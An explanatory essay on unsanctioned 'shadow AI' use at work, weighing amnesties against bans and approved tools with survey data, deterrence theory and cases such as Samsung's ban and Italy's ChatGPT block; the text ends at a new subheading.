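# Amnesty or prohibition for unsanctioned AI use inside organisations

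## Unsanctioned AI use and four policies towards it

Unsanctioned AI use is the use of an AI tool or account for work without the employer's approval. Journalists and security agencies usually call it shadow AI. An employer that wants to reduce it can impose a ban, a rule against AI tools enforced by discipline, technical blocking or both. It can also declare an amnesty, a time-limited promise not to punish past breaches that employees disclose. Either policy can come with an approved tool, an AI service that the employer supplies or permits under its own contract and settings. The argument for amnesty is that punishment leads employees to hide their AI use, and the employer can then do little about the company data they enter. The argument against it is that employees who get away with one breach will expect to get away with the next.

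No employer or researcher seems to have published a before-and-after study of an AI amnesty, so the evidence has to come from research on shadow IT (the older habit of using unapproved technology of any kind), surveys and usage records of AI at work, and tax amnesties, which governments have run for decades. A large part of the problem is judging how far each of these applies to an AI amnesty.

### From shadow IT to shadow AI

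Shadow IT is any hardware, software or online service that people use for work without the IT department's approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on it, *Shadow IT*, in July 2023. One example in the guidance is an employee who keeps company files in a personal cloud account to reach them from another place or device. The agency thought staff usually turned to shadow IT because the official tools were inadequate for a task they had to finish, and rarely out of malice.

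Generative AI fits the same description. Suppose a contracts manager has to summarise a supplier agreement before a meeting. She pastes all forty pages into a chatbot, using her personal account. The summary is good, and nobody asks where it came from. The chatbot's provider now has the agreement, including the prices, but has no contract with her employer covering that account. A consumer service may store such text or use it to improve the product unless particular privacy controls are in place.

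The manager's account is personal because she opened and controls it, even if her employer has bought the business version of the same chatbot. In practice, such accounts are a grey area. In a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog, a security company, around 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved, according to *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026). Some of them may well have thought they were following the rules.

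Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, distinguish this first, conversational wave from a second wave of agents. An agent is software that runs a language model in a loop, with the model choosing actions and tools carrying them out. Suppose an analyst installs one on a work laptop and asks it to compile the monthly sales report. The agent opens whatever files the analyst can open, writes a script that pulls figures from the customer database, and schedules the script for the first of every month. The analyst has not pasted any data into a chatbot, but the unapproved script keeps running after the analyst has forgotten about it. Canale and Soulis stress that agents act with their users' privileges and that the scripts and automations they leave behind are themselves unsanctioned. Most of the survey evidence concerns "AI tools" in general, so it gives little idea of how many employees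 use agents.

### How common it is

The NCSC returned to the subject on 7 September 2026 with a warning specifically about shadow AI. It expected the practice to persist because employees take up new services faster than organisations can assess them, and it advised organisations to try to reduce shadow AI but not count on eliminating it, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The NCSC also pointed out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent gains the agent's data, services and privileges. The document advises organisations to find out why staff use these tools, talk about it openly and supply secure alternatives, which is milder than the call for a crackdown described in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

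The NCSC relied on Microsoft for the scale of the problem. *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports a survey of 2,003 UK employees that Censuswide carried out for Microsoft in October 2025. It found that 71% had ever used consumer AI tools at work that their employer had not approved, and 51% did so weekly. When asked why, 41% said they were used to these tools in private life, and 28% said their company offered no approved option. More people cited familiarity than the lack of an alternative, which is a small sign that providing an approved tool may not end unsanctioned use.

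By far the largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The workplace answers come from about 32,000 workers, according to Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, who ran the study (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Among employees who use AI, 44% had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies (13% rarely, 31% more often), and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

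Lower figures come from the professions. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 34% of respondents used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. The survey covered 1,816 people in 62 countries who worked in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk or global trade. Some of them worked in government departments, as *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026) explains. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports a share of about 27% for this group, which does not represent civil servants in general or those of any one country. The most recent figure is from a Ricoh survey of October 2026. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers in that survey used unapproved tools every month.

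The estimates run from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, and much of the spread comes from wording. Use can be unapproved without being forbidden. When the Melbourne researchers asked employees whether their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 34% reported guidance, 6% a ban and 41% neither, while 19% did not know. Employees in that 41% can use an unapproved chatbot every day without breaking any rule about AI. In the same study, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. "Contravening policy" also includes misuse of approved tools, such as entering customer records that the policy says to keep out.

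Wakefield Research did ask about forbidden use when it surveyed 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US in April 2026. All worked outside IT at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 66% of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. That is nearly as high as Microsoft's figure for the looser category, partly because it is a share of AI users rather than of all staff. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* found that 49% of US workers said in late 2025 that they never used AI in their role. In a workforce like that, 66% of users would be about a third of the staff, though large companies probably have fewer non-users. The Melbourne figure of 44% is also a share of users. Since 27%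 of employees in that study never intentionally used AI at work, it comes to about 32% of all employees.

People also under-report their use. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warned that respondents' wish to look good may have lowered the totals even in their anonymous survey. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate the amount of shadow IT. Telemetry, meaning records of actual tool use from networks, browsers or devices, doesn't rely on self-reporting, but it can miss work done on personal devices, which half of PagerDuty's respondents had used for work tasks with AI. Microsoft and Thomson Reuters, however, benefit from high estimates, because both sell the kind of AI service that would replace the unapproved ones.

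A third is a defensible estimate of the share of staff in an ordinary office who have used AI against their employer's wishes, but not a strong one.

### Unsanctioned use, hidden use and data leakage

An employer worried about shadow AI may be worried about the amount of unsanctioned use, hidden use or data leakage. Unsanctioned use is the broadest of the three. Hidden use is the part of it that the employee conceals or the employer cannot see. Data leakage is sensitive information reaching an AI service that the employer has no contract with or control over. Someone who openly runs a public brochure through an unapproved translation site adds to unsanctioned use, but not to hidden use or data leakage.

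Surveys of secrecy are a poor guide to unsanctioned use, because people also conceal permitted use. In the Melbourne results, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing their use but only 44% said they had ever broken a policy, so at least 17% hid their use while reporting no breach. Their reasons may have nothing to do with fear of discipline. Ivanti, a software company, found that nearly a third of workers kept their AI use from their employer, and the most common reason, at 36%, was to have a "secret advantage" over colleagues, as Fortune (2025) reported. Others worry that AI use might look like cheating or laziness, a concern that the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* lists among the causes of shadow AI. That concern has some support from an experiment in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, in which evaluators marked down colleagues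 who disclosed their AI use.

Secrecy about AI use is also falling without employer amnesties, at least in the US. The share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, in a survey of 2,037 people covered by Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). An employer that held an amnesty during that year and then found fewer workers hiding their AI use could not assume that the amnesty caused the drop.

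The three quantities can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 staff, and 400 of them use unapproved AI tools. Of those 400, 240 hide it. Each user sends 5 sensitive prompts a month. After the firm bans the tools, 280 people still use them, and all 280 hide it.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using unapproved tools | 400 | 280 |
| Staff hiding that use | 240 | 280 |
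| Sensitive prompts a month | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Sensitive prompts from staff who hide their use | 1,200 | 1,400 |

In the table, hidden use has risen by a sixth under the ban and leakage has fallen by almost a third. A security chief who cares about total leakage can correctly call the ban a success, but it has also increased the number of prompts that can't be traced if a client or regulator asks what went where.

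The fall in leakage depends on the people who keep using AI sending no more sensitive prompts than those who stopped, which may not be the case. A ban may well deter occasional users first. If the remaining 280 are the heavy users and average more than about 7 sensitive prompts a month each, total leakage is higher than the 2,000 a month from all 400 users before the ban.

Forgiveness can produce the reverse pattern, reducing hidden use but not leakage. Suppose the same firm offers an amnesty but no approved tool, 200 of the 240 concealers come forward, and everyone goes on working as before. The firm now knows far more about its problem, because hidden use has dropped from 240 people to 40, but leakage stays at 2,000 prompts a month.

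### Four policies

An employer can combine an amnesty for past AI use with a ban on future use. It could announce in one email that anyone who reports past use by 31 March will not be disciplined for it, and that the ban will apply in full from 1 April. An amnesty requires a rule that staff may already have broken, so a firm with no AI policy could offer one only for breaches of something else, such as a duty of confidentiality.

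An employer that has forbidden unapproved AI tools must still decide whether to punish or forgive past use and whether to supply an approved tool. These two choices give four policies.

| | No approved tool | Approved tool supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Punish past use | Ban alone | Ban with approved tools |
| Forgive past use that employees disclose | Amnesty alone | Amnesty with approved tools |

Unapproved tools stay forbidden under all four policies. An employer that says nothing about past use belongs in the top row, because a cautious employee cannot treat silence as an amnesty.

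The grid is useful mainly for working out which comparisons are fair. A firm that goes from a ban alone to an amnesty with approved tools has changed two things. If leakage then falls, the whole reduction may be due to the tools. Isolating the effect of the amnesty requires comparing the two policies in the right-hand column, with the same tools on offer under each.

It also shows that tax amnesties are closest to an amnesty alone. A government that runs one forgives people who admit past evasion but offers them no new, lawful way to get what evasion got them. Tax evidence can therefore help us understand how forgiveness affects disclosure and later conduct, but not what happens when the people forgiven also receive a good substitute for what they gave up.

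### The argument for amnesty

Advocates of amnesty seldom set out their reasoning in steps. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. Bans leave much unsanctioned use in place, and hidden.
2. Approved tools replace unapproved ones.
3. Fear of punishment keeps people silent about what they have done.
4. Forgiveness brings disclosure.
5. Disclosure reduces data leakage.
6. Forgiveness does not raise later breaches.

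Several of these premises are already widely accepted. Butler states the first, that outright bans tend to push the behaviour further out of view. The third appears in the NCSC's 2023 guidance on shadow IT, which recommends a no-blame approach on the grounds that if an organisation punishes one person, others will be reluctant to report their own workarounds. The claim is plausible and comes from people who deal with such cases, but the NCSC gave no data for it and was writing about shadow IT, before most employers had an AI policy to enforce.

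The premises do not all support the same policy. Someone who accepts the first two and doubts the rest has a good argument for supplying approved tools but none for forgiving anybody, and should choose a ban with approved tools. The case for the amnesty itself depends on premises 3 to 5 and fails if any of them is false. If people stay silent for reasons other than fear, a promise not to punish them will not make them talk. If they talk but the firm does nothing useful with what it learns, the data will keep leaking.

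Each step in this chain reduces the amnesty's effect. In the invented firm, 400 users send 2,000 sensitive prompts a month, and 240 of them conceal their use. If fear of punishment keeps half of the concealers quiet, and half of those 120 people believe the promise, 60 come forward. If disclosure then stops half of the 300 sensitive prompts they send each month, the amnesty cuts leakage by 150 prompts a month, or 7.5%. If the firm also supplies an approved tool, and half of the 400 users switch to it without disclosing their earlier use, this silent switching removes 1,000 prompts a month on the same assumptions. Some of the 60 who came forward would have switched anyway, so the amnesty's own contribution is less than 150 prompts.

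Other assumptions would give the amnesty a bigger share, and disclosure may have benefits that a count of future prompts leaves out, such as revealing which contracts employees have already put into a chatbot. Still, the arithmetic explains why the sixth premise matters so much. The worry there is expected forgiveness, the belief that a later amnesty will pardon a breach committed now. If forgiving people prevents 150 sensitive prompts a month, just 30 more employees would cancel that gain if they started using unapproved tools in that belief and each entered 5 sensitive prompts a month.

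## What a ban does

The first premise of the argument for amnesty, that bans leave much unsanctioned use in place and hidden, is a claim about how employees respond to a threat of punishment. Deterrence theory, which economists and criminologists developed to explain crime, is the usual account of that response. It assumes that people compare what they would gain from a breach with what it would probably cost them. A rule deters an employee when

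p × S > b

where p is the chance that the employer detects and punishes the breach, S is the cost of the punishment to the employee, and b is the benefit of breaking the rule.

Suppose the contracts manager who pastes supplier agreements into a chatbot saves time she values at £40 a week, and a written warning would cost her £1,000 in lost bonus and standing. The threat of a warning deters her only if she thinks she has more than a 4% chance of getting one each week. If the penalty is dismissal, and losing her job would cost her £40,000, a weekly chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. But if she works on her own phone, the real chance may be closer to one in ten thousand. The expected penalty is then £4 a week, a tenth of what the chatbot is worth to her.

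In the formula, doubling the certainty of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. In practice certainty usually matters more, because an employer can't threaten much worse than dismissal, while the chance of detection often starts near zero and can rise a long way. Severity can also undermine certainty. If a third of the staff have broken an AI rule, the firm can't dismiss them all, and the staff know it. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) argues that, for security rules in general, monitoring is expensive, there are too many offenders to manage, and unenforced sanctions do not deter. A pardon that employees expect would also lower p.

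Not every study of workplace security finds that certainty matters more than severity. *Do it OR ELSE!* reports that, in an organisation with a strong security programme, the perceived severity of sanctions affected employees' intention to follow the rules, but their perceived certainty did not. Perhaps most employees there already expected to be caught, so perceived certainty varied too little for the researchers to detect an effect.

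### Written bans and technical blocking

A written ban works only through the expected penalty and people's respect for the rule. Technical blocking also makes the rule harder to break, whether or not anyone is punished. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes the usual tools. A secure web gateway can refuse connections to particular AI sites. Data loss prevention software inspects material as it leaves laptops, mail systems or the company network, and can raise an alert, ask the employee for a reason or stop the transfer. Both can leave records, so blocking also tends to make detection more likely.

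A block covers only the devices and networks that the employer manages. Many employees use AI for work on their own devices, and an office gateway cannot block a phone on a mobile network. Blocking probably still reduces document leaks more than it reduces AI use. The contracts manager can type a question about supplier law into her phone in seconds, but moving a forty-page agreement onto it takes effort and may leave a trace. An employer that mainly fears losing whole files therefore gains more from a block than one that wants its staff to stop using AI.

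### Why staff break IT rules

Kirlappos and colleagues analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational in the US and UK and found that many broke security rules because official procedures interfered with their work. They found little of the ignorance or defiance that security managers often blame. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Security measures had blocked the main task of 53 participants, and 43 had responded by working outside the rules. Another 47 said that following procedure slowed them down, and 38 had at times devised their own solutions because IT support was slow. One described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime.

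Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the substitutes employees invent when they think they can't comply. These seem safe enough to the employees but are often less safe than they believe. One participant copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, and admitted this was not perfect. An employee who removes the client's name before pasting a contract into a chatbot takes a similar risk, because the prices and terms may still identify the client.

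These interviews are good evidence of motives but poor evidence of frequency. The participants were recruited through a newsletter, so they may have been unusually interested in security. They were paid about $40, and the firm's chief information security officer had promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviews also predate generative AI by almost a decade, but the same motive appears in Microsoft's survey, where 28% of the unsanctioned users said their company offered no approved option.

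An unmet need explains why people want to break a rule. Many of them also have to justify the breach to themselves, and criminologists call the excuses they use neutralisation. Someone may say that no one was hurt, or that loyalty to the team came first. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organisations about such excuses for using shadow IT. The excuse that predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and its actual use was the "metaphor of the ledger", the idea that good conduct earns credit that offsets an occasional breach. A contracts manager who has stayed late all month, for example, may feel that she has earned the use of a chatbot. Most studies in the field measure only intentions, so their measure of actual use makes this one more useful.

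*Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) is the best comparison of excuses with threats. It draws on a survey of 615 employees of one multinational in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six short stories in which a character broke a security rule, for example by sharing a password or carrying data on an unencrypted drive, and said how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers then estimated how strongly several attitudes predicted that answer.

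| Factor | Estimated effect on intention to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Belief that the act is morally wrong | −0.47 |
| Neutralisation (excuses) | +0.20 |
| Shame | −0.12 |
| Formal sanctions (such as dismissal) | Not significant |
| Informal sanctions (disapproval of others) | Not significant |

Employees who were one standard deviation above average in moral belief were about half a standard deviation less willing to break the rule, with the other factors held constant. Vance and colleagues also multiplied each person's estimate of the certainty of sanctions by their estimate of the severity, the p × S of deterrence theory, and found that the product had no significant effect on willingness to break the rule.

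That doesn't prove that threats are useless. Adding sanctions to a simpler version of the model raised the share of variation it explained by 5.3 percentage points to 13.0%, a small but statistically significant gain. Adding neutralisation raised it by a further 9.3 points. People who expect punishment for an act may also be more likely to think it wrong, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two well. A firm's willingness to punish could even help persuade staff that a rule is serious.

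Pooled analyses of deterrence in information security range from a medium-sized effect to no remarkable effect. The effect may depend on where people work. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* tested whether severe sanctions and a higher risk of a data breach discouraged executives from using shadow IT. These deterred the Italians, as predicted. Among the Germans, a self-serving business culture outweighed both cybersecurity awareness and a strong IT use policy.

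The large effect of moral belief is the result that counts most against a ban on AI. Few people think it is wrong to get help with a summary, even if they would never knowingly expose a client's prices. A ban on all AI tools forbids both acts, so employees probably feel less morally bound by it. A rule against entering client data, with the reason given, is more likely to match what employees already believe.

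### What has happened after AI bans

Samsung's ban is the best-known company ban. According to Bello and Hastings, Samsung allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about twenty days three of them had submitted semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting. Samsung then banned such tools, and a memo warned staff that misuse could lead to "termination", as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. The ban covered company-owned devices, according to Android Central's *Samsung bans staff from using ChatGPT and similar AI tools*, so it was weakest on employees' own devices, where Samsung could see least of what they did.

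Samsung began revising its position in late 2025. On 22 June 2026 it announced that it was giving ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding tool Codex to all its employees in South Korea and to its consumer devices division worldwide (TechBriefly, 2026). The enterprise version has controls over data protection and user access, according to AI News.

Samsung's reversal is thin evidence that bans fail, though advocates of amnesty can read it that way. The 2023 leaks happened while Samsung allowed ChatGPT, so they show the danger of permission without controls. Samsung has not published figures on AI use or leakage during the ban. The ban may have worked tolerably well for three years as a stopgap, until the company could buy a version of the tool it trusted. The reversal does show that at least one large employer with valuable secrets came to prefer a controlled tool to none.

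#### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT is a better test of technical blocking. The Italian data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month. Because the decision was sudden and covered one country, researchers could use public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, before and after the decision.

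The first result to circulate came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban. That figure refers to the chance that a developer affiliated with an organisation published a software release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The paper's broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers without an affiliation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the third business day.

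Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain to compare the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and tasks) and less experienced developers produced slightly more than before. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead reports an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian users' productivity. The productivity lost without ChatGPT in 2023 was therefore somewhere between small and moderate, at least for a few days. Current tools can do far more, so obeying a ban probably reduces productivity more now, and people are probably more tempted to break it.

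People also looked for ways round the block. In the 2023 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, Italian searches rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of the less easily detected entry points to Tor, an anonymising network, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. None of these figures measures the share of ChatGPT users who carried on using it. People can search for a VPN without going on to use one, and the index doesn't count the people searching.

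Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid AI tools on their own devices and networks, so people who carried on using them probably did so mainly on private devices at home. If so, part of the use moved from places that an employer could monitor to places that it could not. This is what we would expect from the first premise, although the researchers inferred the shift and did not observe it.

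An employer's ban would differ from the Italian one in two ways, with opposite effects on compliance. The Italian authority acted against a provider and did not threaten individual users with dismissal, so the episode shows the effect of blocking without deterrence. Italians could also still use other AI tools, including Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot. A company that bans all AI tools removes those substitutes, which would give employees more reason to get round the ban.

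#### What employees say they would do

Survey respondents are more defiant when asked directly about bans. In a 2024 survey by Software AG, a German software company, 46% said they would keep using their AI tools even if their employer banned them. Advocates of softer policies often quote this figure, but it is weak evidence because the question is hypothetical and respondents risked nothing by saying they would defy a ban. They did not know whether the employer would block the tools, monitor their use or dismiss the first person it caught, and according to deterrence theory those details determine whether people comply. People also tend to overstate how unwilling they are to give something up.

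Even taken at face value, the figure is consistent with a fairly effective ban, because more than half did not say they would carry on. In the earlier 1,000-person example, a much weaker ban still cut leakage by almost a third.

Reports of past conduct are better evidence. In PagerDuty's survey, 66% of AI users had used tools they believed were forbidden, so a written rule had not stopped them. But the survey has no comparison group of similar companies without such rules, and the figure leaves out employees who obeyed and never used AI. The evidence supports the claim that written bans leave a good deal of use in place, but an employer can't tell from it whether its own ban would remove a tenth of that use or half.

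### A model in which prohibition cannot work

Recent writing on shadow AI often treats the failure of bans as settled. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, summarises the literature as finding that restrictive regimes encourage informal use and increase risk. Canale and Soulis write that prohibition alone does not solve the problem, and they cite a quantitative model by Bello and Hastings in which risk under prohibition stays close to its baseline.

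The model scores five levels of AI governance, from prohibition at Level 1 to an "optimized" system at Level 5. It first counts how many of seven families of technical control, such as web gateways and data loss prevention, are active at each level:

coverage = active control families ÷ 7

It then estimates a baseline gap, meaning the part of existing AI risk frameworks that an employer cannot enforce when employees use their own accounts. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of what the frameworks nominally cover remains enforceable in that situation:

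baseline gap = 1 − 0.25 × (nominal coverage ÷ total) ≈ 0.77

Technical controls close the gap in proportion to their number:

gap at a given level = baseline gap × (1 − 0.90 × coverage)

At the model's prohibition level, the employer has a policy but no technical controls. Coverage is 0 ÷ 7, so the bracket equals 1 and the gap stays at 0.77. The same calculation for the other levels gives the rest of the table.

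| Level | Active control families | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

The model's baseline is the gap at Level 1, which is prohibition, so the finding that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline follows from the definition. The model has no separate level for a company with no policy, so it can't show whether a ban is better or worse than having none. The composite score for prohibition also reflects an assumption. It is about 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and everything above the minimum comes from the 23% of framework coverage assumed to be enforceable at the start.

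Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They call the model directional, not empirical, and say that coverage rises by construction. They also varied the assumed quarter between 0.15 and 0.40 and found that the gap always shrank from one level to the next. That check does not support the result about bans, because the assumption changes the baseline and the prohibition level by exactly the same amount.

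The model leaves out deterrence. It has no term for the chance of detection, the size of the penalty or the number of employees who obey. It also represents a ban in its weakest possible form. If a company backed its ban with a web gateway and data loss prevention, the same formula would give coverage of 2 ÷ 7 and a gap of 0.57, which is better than the "awareness" level. The reasonable lesson is that a rule without enforcement has no technical effect, which nobody disputes. Canale and Soulis should not have used the model as evidence of how employees behave under a ban.

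### Where a ban is the best policy

A ban makes most sense where a single disclosure does lasting harm, such as the loss of legal privilege. In *Heppner*, a US case that Bello and Hastings discuss, a court ruled in 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the related protection for trial preparation covered case-strategy material that a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant. The ruling concerned a defendant, not a law firm's employee, so it does not settle what happens when a paralegal does the same, but a cautious firm would not want to be the test case. If one prompt can lose a client its protection, preventing even a third of such prompts is very valuable, and an accurate record of the rest does little to make up for the loss.

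Health records raise a similar problem in the US, where providers of consumer AI tools generally do not sign the agreement that health privacy law requires of companies handling patient data. The case for a ban is clearest for classified information, where both sides of the deterrence formula favour it. Staff may work on closed networks in rooms where they cannot bring a phone, so the employer can block nearly every route to an outside service and can expect to catch many of those who try to use one.

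Most offices aren't like that. In 2026 the bank CB Financial Services discovered that an employee had used a personal account on a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank treated the incident as material and reported it to the US securities regulator. According to Bello and Hastings, it then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. Blocking sites would not by itself stop an employee from using a personal device on another network, but tighter access can help on any device because employees cannot upload records they cannot open.

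The cost of data breaches is another argument for strictness. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's 2025 study, in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Where shadow AI was widespread, the average breach cost about $670,000 more. Poor security may explain part of that difference, since a company that cannot see its employees' AI tools may miss other security problems too. Only 37% of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, so the study is not evidence that bans had been tried and failed.

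The case for a ban is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because agents act with their users' privileges and are easier to police. To compile a sales report from the customer database, for example, an agent generally has to run on a machine or account connected to that database, and employers usually manage those machines and accounts. Employers can also raise the chance of detection with tools such as Canale and Soulis's open detector for unsanctioned agents on company computers. An employer could reasonably tolerate some chatbot use while forbidding employees to install agents and blocking the installation.

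Evidence on how such bans work in practice is still lacking, but one difficulty is foreseeable. When a firm removes an agent, the scripts it wrote stay behind, and the employee who set it up may be the only person who knows where to find them. Dismissing that employee immediately would enforce the ban but could leave a script copying customer data every month.

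## Approved tools and data leakage

The second premise of the argument for amnesty is that approved tools replace unapproved ones. An employer that buys an approved tool also assumes that company data is safer there than in the tool it replaces. Often both are the same chatbot, run by the same provider on the same kind of servers, and the only difference is whether the account belongs to the employer or the employee.

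### One document in two accounts

Suppose the contracts manager from the earlier example uses ChatGPT to summarise her forty-page supplier agreement. The agreement moves from her employer's systems to OpenAI's whether she uses a company account or a personal one. Only the upload to her personal account counts as data leakage, because a contract between OpenAI and her employer covers the company account.

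By default, OpenAI does not train its models on inputs or outputs from its business plans, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. On the personal plans (Free, Plus and Pro), it may do so unless the user opts out in the settings, according to Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT FAQs*. An employee can therefore get much the same treatment in a personal account by opting out, but her employer cannot check that she did. If she pastes in a single contract, training is probably the smaller danger, because a model rarely reproduces a text it has seen only once. The stored copy is a bigger worry, because anyone who gets her password can read it.

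In a personal account, that copy stays until she deletes the chat. OpenAI then removes it from her view immediately and from its own systems within 30 days, unless it has de-identified the data or keeps it for legal reasons. If she uploaded the agreement as a file, she has to separately delete any copy saved in her file library, and a copy she added to a project stays until she deletes the file or the project, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

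Employers using ChatGPT Enterprise, or the plans for education and healthcare, decide how long to keep data, according to the privacy commitments that OpenAI updated in January 2026. ChatGPT's listing in Slack's app directory gives 90 days as the minimum retention period for workspaces. An employee who deletes a chat from a personal account the same day could be rid of it sooner, but with a workplace plan the employer doesn't have to rely on her remembering to delete it.

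Company accounts also differ in their protections, depending on the plan. On the Team plan, each user controlled whether their conversations were kept, according to terms OpenAI set out in response to a legal demand for user data. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats. The order covered Team and personal accounts but not Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. A firm on the Team plan therefore had less control over deletion than it may have supposed, even though it had a contract.

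Business and personal accounts differ most when something goes wrong or someone leaves. Business accounts can use the employer's own sign-in system, so the IT department can shut the manager out on her last day. If she used a personal account, she still has the supplier's prices in it when she starts her next job. Enterprise customers can also use a compliance interface, which lets their software search and export stored material. If the supplier asks which AI services have received its agreement, the employer can search the stored material for it. With a personal account, a web gateway may have recorded that she visited the site, but the employer can't open the account to see what she entered.

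These are OpenAI's terms, and other providers' terms differ. An employer has to check the terms of the plan it is buying, and recheck them from time to time because providers change them.

### Whether staff switch

The most useful evidence on switching is telemetry from Netskope, a company that sells software for monitoring and blocking cloud services and therefore gains when employers worry about personal accounts. Its figures cover October 2024 to October 2025, as TechCentral.ie reported. Over that year the share of workplace AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share on company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Some people used both, and ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* makes clear that the 47% includes them. Netskope's European figures, which Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy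 violations* reports, moved further in the same direction. Subtracting the people who used both from each total gives three separate groups:

| Share of AI users | Worldwide, start | Worldwide, end | Europe, start | Europe, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | 74% | 38% | 72% | 28% |
| Both kinds of account | 4% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Company accounts only | 21% | 53% | 21% | 57% |

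This looks like large-scale replacement, and it comes from a seller that would gain more from bad news. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. An organisation that began with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300, 141 of them (47%) on personal accounts. The number of people using personal accounts would therefore have risen by about 80%, even though their share of users fell by two fifths. The calculation is rough because it treats averages across many organisations as if they described one, but the increase is too large to be a rounding error.

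We therefore can't work out from the percentages how many people switched. All 78 original personal users may have kept using personal accounts while most newcomers started on company accounts, or most of the 78 may have switched while new personal users replaced them. The figures do suggest that most of the growth was in company accounts. Without those accounts, many of the 200 newcomers would presumably have opened personal ones.

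Approved tools may not deserve all the credit even for that. Nine in ten organisations in the Netskope data blocked at least some AI applications, and the average organisation was actively blocking ten. The number of AI applications that Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, yet the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope concludes that blocking works, but people may have settled on a few famous chatbots, as they usually do with new kinds of software. Blocking and approved tools also arrived together, so the telemetry cannot separate their effects. And if people moved to their own phones, they would disappear from the network, which would look like success in the telemetry.

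A small but growing group of people use both personal and company accounts, which Netskope sees as a sign that company versions still lack convenience or features. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reports a similar explanation from interviews with managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The managers thought approved tools reduced the risk but did not fully displace unapproved ones, particularly where staff found the official tool less capable or harder to get. One said that people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived and that "the inertia of that has continued". Several organisations restricted public tools only after supplying an alternative. The only organisation that reported no unsanctioned use credited early and comprehensive blocking. Because these are managers' impressions, they are better evidence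 of why staff keep using unapproved tools than of how many do.

#### Approving a product without supplying an account

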